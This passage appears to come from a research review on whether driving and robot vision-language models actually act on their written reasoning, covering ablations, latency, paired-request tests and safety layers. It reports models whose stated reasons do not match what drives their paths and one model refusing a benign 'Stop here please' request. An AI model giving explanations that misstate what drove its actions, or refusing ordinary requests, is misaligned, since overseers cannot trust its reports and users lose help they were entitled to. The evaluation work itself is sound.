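Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis as a general explanation for such results. Under this hypothesis, driving models learn to plan mainly from shortcuts, such as the car's speed and recent path, and the written reasoning is a by-product.

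To test this, they trained several versions of the same VLM, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 50,000 driving situations. Each version lacked different information. They then scored the planned paths over three seconds, both against recorded driving and in a closed-loop test:

| Information used in training | Score against recordings | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.4 |
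| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The version without reasoning or images did as well as the complete one. This result reflects the test as well as the models, because a car's recent motion is often enough to predict its next three seconds.

Manalu and colleagues object that this kind of comparison involves separately trained models. A model trained to write reasoning might rely on it, even if a model trained without it learns another way to reach the same score. Equal scores show that a model can plan well without reasoning, but not that the first model doesn't use its reasoning.

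Song and colleagues partly answer this by testing a trained model. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. This is better evidence, but they left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and a path can change somewhat without changing the score.

They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path then switched direction too, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction. When the car's recorded motion and the written reasoning conflicted, the motion clearly had more influence on these models' planned paths.

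The problem also affects GPT-4o, a larger, general-purpose model. Song and colleagues gave it, without further training, a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's speed. The end of the path it planned moved by an average of 2.55 metres, about 1.35 times as far as if it had just followed the false figure. GPT-4o still described the scene correctly.

The training explanations may contribute to the loose link between the model's text and its path. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them after the fact, with access to the driver's future path. Alpamayo-R1's training explanations were also written after the fact. Foutter and colleagues also found only a loose link between text and path when an annotator compared 200 pairs of explanations from two versions of Alpamayo. Further training often improved the path even when the explanation was no better or didn't fit the scene.

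In the cyclist scene, a model that mostly continues the car's recent motion would keep following the bicycle, even if it wrote reasons for overtaking.

### When the text does steer the action

Two studies changed the stated reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, and reached different conclusions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the researchers gave the model a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption.

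*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed the action stated in the reasoning, such as whether the gripper should close. This changed the gripper command in 18.8% of the edited steps, a smaller share than when gibberish replaced the reasoning. The arm's approach changed by only 0.1 millimetres.

A possible explanation is that text matters most when it contains information missing from the model's other inputs. The corrected reasoning contained the robot's real goal, which the corrupted instruction had hidden. A stated gripper movement adds less, because the model can also use the camera image to decide when to close the gripper.

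In a small experiment on a single driving scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with five conflicting versions, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. One of the models, OpenREAD, planned much the same path each time when it had the camera images. It began to follow the text only when the researchers hid the images.

The text never affected Alpamayo-1.5, even without images. That conflicts with the larger study by Manalu and colleagues, where Alpamayo was the model most sensitive to meaning. The larger study deserves more weight because it covers 349 events, recorded in the format Alpamayo was built for. But an average over many events can hide scenes in which the text has no effect.

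If this explanation is right, written reasoning could matter a great deal when a passenger is in a hurry, because a road-facing camera cannot show the urgency. None of these driving studies edited a reason like passenger urgency.

### Written choices and planned paths

In *CARE-Drive*, gpt-4.1 writes its reasons and its choice as one text, so reasons written before the choice can influence it. The large effects of the reasoning templates suggest that they do. An explanation written after the choice can't have caused it.

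A VLA model may have a separate path generator that doesn't depend on the text in this way. In the Alpamayo models, the generator draws on the internal state of the language part, which also contains information from the images. ORION's generator uses a dedicated planning signal from the language model instead of the written text. Either generator could learn to ignore the stated reasons and rely on the other information it receives.

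Design doesn't explain all the differences between the models. AutoVLA produces its path in the same sequence as its reasoning, as gpt-4.1 does with its choice, yet it was less sensitive to the content of the reasoning than Alpamayo-1.5. Training seems to matter too. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning, which according to Chembu and colleagues included a reward for agreement between reasoning and path. The effect of swapping in another scene's decision was 14% of the camera effect in Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 2% in Alpamayo-R1.

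When a VLM only advises, a car that announces it will stay behind won't then overtake unless the conventional software fails. It is still uncertain whether the VLM's stated reasons produced its choice.

Suryana and colleagues required gpt-4.1 to acknowledge that overtaking broke the traffic rules, so that a decision to overtake would reflect a trade-off and not ignorance of the law. All the explanations they checked included this acknowledgment. This shows that the model could mention the rule, but not how much the rule affected its decision, because the acknowledgment appeared both when the model overtook and when it stayed behind.

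Researchers could use the method of Manalu and colleagues to change "overtaking is illegal" to "overtaking is legal here" in the model's written reasoning, then have the model finish its answer from that point. Comparing the resulting overtaking rate with the rate after a paraphrase would show whether the sentence affected the choice. The model would have to be able to continue from edited text, which is easy to arrange with an openly available one.

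### What one failed test can show

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact and omits its true causes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. Explanations are always selective. A driver who says "I braked for the child" gives a real reason for braking, even if they leave out the wet road that also made them brake earlier.

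A model's explanation can accurately report what influenced its driving even if editing the explanation doesn't change the driving. For example, a model might detect a cyclist and use that information separately to write its explanation and to plan its path. Removing the cyclist from the explanation would then leave the path unchanged.

To test whether the report was accurate, researchers would have to remove the cyclist from the images instead.

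## Simulator and road tests, and the step from choices to safety

In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move a real or simulated vehicle, and each decision changes the situation the model responds to next. A late answer or a misheard request can change the result of such a test, though neither would affect a score for written choices.

### The simulated drive in CARE-Drive

Suryana and colleagues connected gpt-4.1 to a simulated car in CARLA, with the reason list and branching reasoning in the prompt. The car came up behind the cyclist and matched the cyclist's speed while waiting for an answer. They asked the model for short answers to limit the wait. They sent each query twice and planned to settle any disagreement with a third, but the two answers always matched. The car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind the cyclist when another car was coming.

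This matches the earlier runs with short answers. The drive also showed that ordinary control software can carry out the choice. Suryana and colleagues also wanted to confirm that the model's decision boundaries match overtakes a car can physically complete, but the only overtake happened with no oncoming traffic. Testing a boundary would require a series of gaps in oncoming traffic, ranging from too short to ample, with the car pulling out at some of them.

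The researchers didn't drive the version with unlimited answers, where most of the model's sensitivity had appeared.

Querying a model twice, with a third query to break ties, also makes it look steadier than it is. If the model chooses to overtake with probability p on a single query, it does so with probability 3p² − 2p³ under this procedure. A 10% rate of overtaking on single queries would therefore fall to 2.8%.

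### The time a pass needs

Whether a choice to overtake is safe depends on how long the car needs the opposite lane. In *CARE-Drive*, the car starts 10 metres behind a cyclist riding at 13 km/h. It has to close those 10 metres, pass a bicycle about 2 metres long, clear its own length of about 4 metres and leave another 10 metres before moving back in. That makes 26 metres gained on the cyclist. If the car starts at the cyclist's speed and accelerates steadily at a, the time is:

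t = √(2 × 26 / a)

Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car completes the pass in 5.1 seconds and ends just below the 50 km/h limit. At half that acceleration, the pass takes 7.2 seconds.

During the 5.1 seconds, the overtaking car covers 44 metres and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 71 metres, so the pass uses 115 metres of road. When the overtaking car pulls out, the two vehicles are closing at 63 km/h, and 115 metres corresponds to a TTC of 6.6 seconds. The TTC must be longer than the pass because it assumes constant speeds, while the overtaking car is accelerating.

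Suryana and colleagues count TTC from the passing phase. If that means the moment when its front reaches the back of the bicycle, about 1.9 seconds of the pass remain. The table gives the time left between the car's return to its lane and the moment the two vehicles would meet:

| TTC | Time to spare, TTC counted from the passing phase | Time to spare, TTC counted from pulling out |
|---|---|---|
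| 1.7 s | none, the pass fails | none, the pass fails |
| 3.4 s | 1.1 s | none, the pass fails |
| 5.1 s | 2.6 s | none, the pass fails |
| 6.8 s | 4.0 s | 0.1 s |
| 8.5 s | 5.5 s | 1.2 s |

A TTC of 8.5 seconds is a comfortable gap when measured the researchers' way, so the model's tendency to overtake there with unlimited answers is physically defensible. But if a developer gave the model a TTC measured while the car was still following the bicycle, 8.5 seconds would mean a much tighter gap.

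Overtaking is harder to defend at the 3.4-second gap. The fitted equation predicts overtaking in about 53% of runs at that gap when a vehicle is behind, and even in the generous column, the margin is only 1.1 seconds. A wet road, a slower car or a cyclist who speeds up could eliminate it.

### The time an answer needs

These figures assume that the car acts at once. In the scene with the oncoming car, gpt-4.1 with branching reasoning took an average of 5.6 seconds to give a short answer and 19.6 seconds to give one with no length limit. If the car drives at the cyclist's speed while it waits for the answer, the gap to the oncoming car shrinks by about 99 metres in the first case and 342 metres in the second.

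Including the 115 metres for the pass, the car would need about 214 metres of clear road when it sends the query for a short answer, and about 460 metres for an unlimited one. At the closing speed of 63 km/h, those distances correspond to TTCs of 12 and 26 seconds. If the TTC is 8.5 seconds when the car sends the query, a short answer arrives with 2.9 seconds left.

The simulated drive didn't expose this problem because the answer that arrived while another car was approaching was "stay behind", which the simulated car was already doing. A delay is harmful mainly when the answer is to go.

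Some newer models answer faster when the task is simpler. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken requests into vehicle commands, in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They spoke 30 requests into a laptop, with no car attached. Speech-recognition software transcribed each request, and a language model chose a command. Going from speech to command took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-5.2, 3.7 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.8 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

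Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 17.5 seconds on average for the language step alone, and its slowest response took 105 seconds from start to finish. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models with built-in step-by-step reasoning are unsuitable for this job. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one such model in one configuration, though they also gave up on testing Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow. They are right to report the slowest response as well as the average, because a single late answer can cause a crash.

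Picking a command from a short list is also much easier than weighing thirteen reasons about a picture, so these times don't show how quickly GPT-5.2 would answer the *CARE-Drive* prompt.

Another approach avoids making the car wait for the language model. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, describe AsyncDriver, a system in which the planner updates the path at its usual rate while the language model supplies guidance more slowly. This keeps the car under continuous control, but the guidance may refer to a gap in traffic that has since closed, so the planner would still have to check the gap before pulling out.

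### Passenger requests in moving cars

In the Talk2Drive field experiment, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 in a real car to interpret what the person on board said. Suryana and colleagues cite this work as evidence that spoken time pressure can change how an automated vehicle drives. The main measure was the takeover rate, or how often the human took control. According to *LLM4AD* (2024), takeovers fell by at least 56.3% in every driving scenario and disappeared in some. Adding a memory of earlier trips reduced them by up to a further 65.2% in parking-lot tests, where the car followed a fixed path and only its speed changed.

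*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports a similar comparison with a VLM inside the vehicle. Participants made each trip twice, once with a conventional controller on default settings and once with the VLM adjusting the controller. With direct instructions, the takeover rate was 19.44% for the conventional controller and 5.56% for the VLM system. With indirect remarks, the rates were 36.11% and 8.33%.

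Thirty-six trips per condition would produce those percentages, with 7 takeovers against 2 for direct instructions and 13 against 3 for indirect remarks. If there were 36 trips per condition, the difference for direct instructions could be chance, but the difference for indirect remarks probably isn't.

In both experiments, people took over less often from a car that adapted to them. The experiments don't measure sensitivity to a request, because they compare different systems given the same request. A low takeover rate is also a doubtful sign of safety, since a passenger who is late may be happy with a car that takes risks.

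Much of the work from 2026 uses recorded drives. In their third case study, Greer and colleagues gave a planner passenger-style instructions from the doScenes dataset and found that these prevented some rare but severe planning failures. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same dataset and notes that its instructions closely match what the recorded driver did. Such instructions partly reveal the recorded path, so a planned path closer to the recording doesn't show that the planner would handle a request the driver never carried out. The planner in that study still produced a path when the instruction was unsafe or unrealistic.

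*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) avoids the first problem by recording prompts spoken during the drive, before anyone knew the outcome. Its intersection test also freezes the recording 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line and, at each point, tells the model to make every legal manoeuvre in turn. The camera frames and the car's past movement stay the same across these instructions, which isolates the instruction's effect, but the frozen scene can't react to the model's plan.

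### Changing only the request

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in closed-loop simulation. It uses pairs of opposite requests that are both feasible, such as turning left and going straight at the same junction. Both requests in a pair start from the same simulated scene with the same random seed. On these left-or-straight pairs, a model that always turns left completes half of the requests but none of the pairs.

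In CARLA, six driving models attempted 64 pairs of opposite requests, each in three wordings, for 384 drives per model. Only 118 of the 2,304 drives fully succeeded, and in 110 of those (93.2%) the same model failed the opposite request. You et al. conclude that the models mostly repeat one default behaviour.

The 93.2% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Alpamayo-1.5 succeeded in about 8% of its drives. If those successes occurred at random, the opposite request would fail in about 92% of the cases where one request succeeded. It actually failed in 27 of 31, or 87%.

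LMDrive, an earlier model built to follow language instructions in CARLA, gives better evidence of a fixed habit. It completed 14 requests in all three wordings, which accounts for 42 of its 47 successes, and it never completed the opposite request. Random successes would be less consistent, so it probably did have a fixed habit in those scenes.

You et al. also measured how far apart the two drives in a pair were, using 30 further pairs in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. This measure is closer to what sensitivity means here. Alpamayo-1.5's two drives differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and by a median of 0.21 km/h on the tasks that required different speeds. It had no collisions and never left the road, so it would have got full marks on a test of safety alone. SimLingo responded more, with medians of 2.61 metres and 3.51 km/h, but it completed only one of the 30 pairs.

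Passing or following another road user is the task closest to the cyclist scene. The benchmark tests passing order in four CARLA scenes. The six models tried each scene with three wordings, for a total of 72 attempts at a pair. Alpamayo-1.5 made the only successful attempt.

In six further CARLA cases, the models were asked to do something dangerous or impossible, such as overtaking immediately when it was unsafe or following less than a second behind another vehicle. Across the six models, only 7 of the 36 drives were safe, but the model did the forbidden thing it was asked to do in just 3, so most of the unsafe drives were not caused by obedience. The published totals don't show what any model did when asked for the unsafe overtake.

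A model can also lose points for declining an unsafe request. In an example from *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), the planner avoided a collision by going straight instead of following the instruction, but its driving score fell because it left the route. An evaluator who looked only at the score would prefer a planner that followed the route despite the danger.

The requests in these paired tests name a manoeuvre, lane, speed or destination. A passenger who mentions being late gives a reason to hurry but leaves the manoeuvre to the car. Researchers could test this cue the same way, by comparing how the car drives behind a simulated cyclist after "I'm late for work" and after "I'm in no rush".

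### Evidence from a deployed car

The Tesla video behind the Delft studies shows a deployed system, but Suryana and colleagues don't say whether its software uses a VLM, so the video can't count as evidence about how VLMs drive. A single recording also can't show which cue kept the car behind the cyclist.

An official report on a single car that crossed into the opposite lane would have the same limitation. It could establish that the car crossed and whether there was oncoming traffic. To identify the cue responsible, investigators would have to replay the logged scene through the same software with one element changed, and they would need to know which part of the software chose the manoeuvre.

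### How many clean runs a low error rate takes

With short answers, gpt-4.1 stayed behind in all 30 runs with an oncoming car. Suppose that overtaking there would have been unsafe, and that the model's true rate of unsafe choices is p. The probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

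(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

Thirty clean runs therefore can't rule out an unsafe choice in about one encounter out of eleven.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe choices is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 runs without a single unsafe choice. At 5.6 seconds each, run one after another, these would take about 47 hours. If one unsafe choice turned up, they would need about 47,000 runs. These figures are for one prompt, and repeating the 30,000 runs for each of the 120 conditions in the second stage of *CARE-Drive* would take 3.6 million runs.

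Even an unsafe choice rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If 100,000 cars each met this situation once a day, that rate would produce ten unsafe choices daily. The oncoming driver may brake in time to prevent a crash, but a manufacturer could hardly rely on that.

Repeated runs of one prompt also reveal only the errors that come from randomness in the model's output. If the prompt gives the wrong TTC, or the model misreads the picture in the same way each time, all 30,000 runs share the mistake. Sending each query twice also misses such mistakes. Running the model once on each of 30,000 different scenes would be more informative, if the scenes represented the roads where the car will drive. This would limit how high the average error rate could be, but the model could still fail often in a few kinds of scene.

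### A fixed safety layer

Bao and colleagues argue that safety can't depend on the choice of model or prompt, because models differ in their tendencies and their answers vary at random. They propose that the language model only rank safe options, with conventional software enforcing this limit. The software would allow a choice only if it kept the car in a state that engineers had certified as safe, and would otherwise replace it with the nearest permitted action.

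For the cyclist scene, a simple version could calculate a margin:

h = distance to the oncoming car − distance the pass uses up − safety distance

The car may pull out only if h is zero or more. Suppose the TTC is 8.5 seconds while the car is still following the cyclist, which puts the oncoming car 149 metres away. The pass uses 115 metres of that gap, leaving 34. If engineers require a two-second margin at the closing speed at the end of the pass, the safety distance is about 55 metres, so h is 34 − 55 = −21 metres. The car therefore stays behind the cyclist, regardless of the model's answer or whether anyone is in a hurry.

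Conditions change during a pass, so the software has to keep checking. Bao and colleagues mention control barrier functions, which do this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly the car may let it fall, so a car that starts with a positive margin keeps one as long as it can satisfy the condition. If the oncoming car accelerates when the overtaking car is already beside the bicycle, the overtaking car may have no action that satisfies it. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst plausible behaviour of other drivers when they set the safety distance.

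Within such limits, differences between models could be useful. Bao and colleagues suggest using a cautious model in bad weather or near cyclists, and a brisker one when conditions are good or the passenger's need is urgent. They add that this would require closed-loop tests, which their study of written choices didn't include.

With a safety layer in place, driving results no longer describe the model alone. If one model always chooses to overtake and another does so only when the gap is long enough, both produce the same drives and the same number of crashes behind a strict safety layer. A manufacturer could conclude that the first model judges gaps well even though the layer has been rejecting most of its choices. Recording each choice before the layer acts on it, and reporting how often the layer intervenes, would distinguish the model's performance from the layer's.

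The layer also depends on correct measurements. If the sensors miss an oncoming motorcycle, h is wrong, and the software will approve the pass as it would on a clear road.

The layer would miss some errors because they don't break its safety rules. In the laptop test by Feakins and colleagues, a driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recognition passed on empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change lanes to the left. A layer that checks only for collisions would have allowed this if the left lane had been free. When another driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't help. A layer that only rejects dangerous commands wouldn't catch this failure, so it would also need a rule for requests that the model fails to carry out.

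The engineers would also have to decide whether the permitted actions include crossing the double line. If they exclude it, the car always follows the cyclist, and the model's weighing of comfort, delay and law has no effect on this road. If they allow it when the lane is clear for long enough, the layer prevents the head-on collision, and the model's choice determines whether the car breaks the law.
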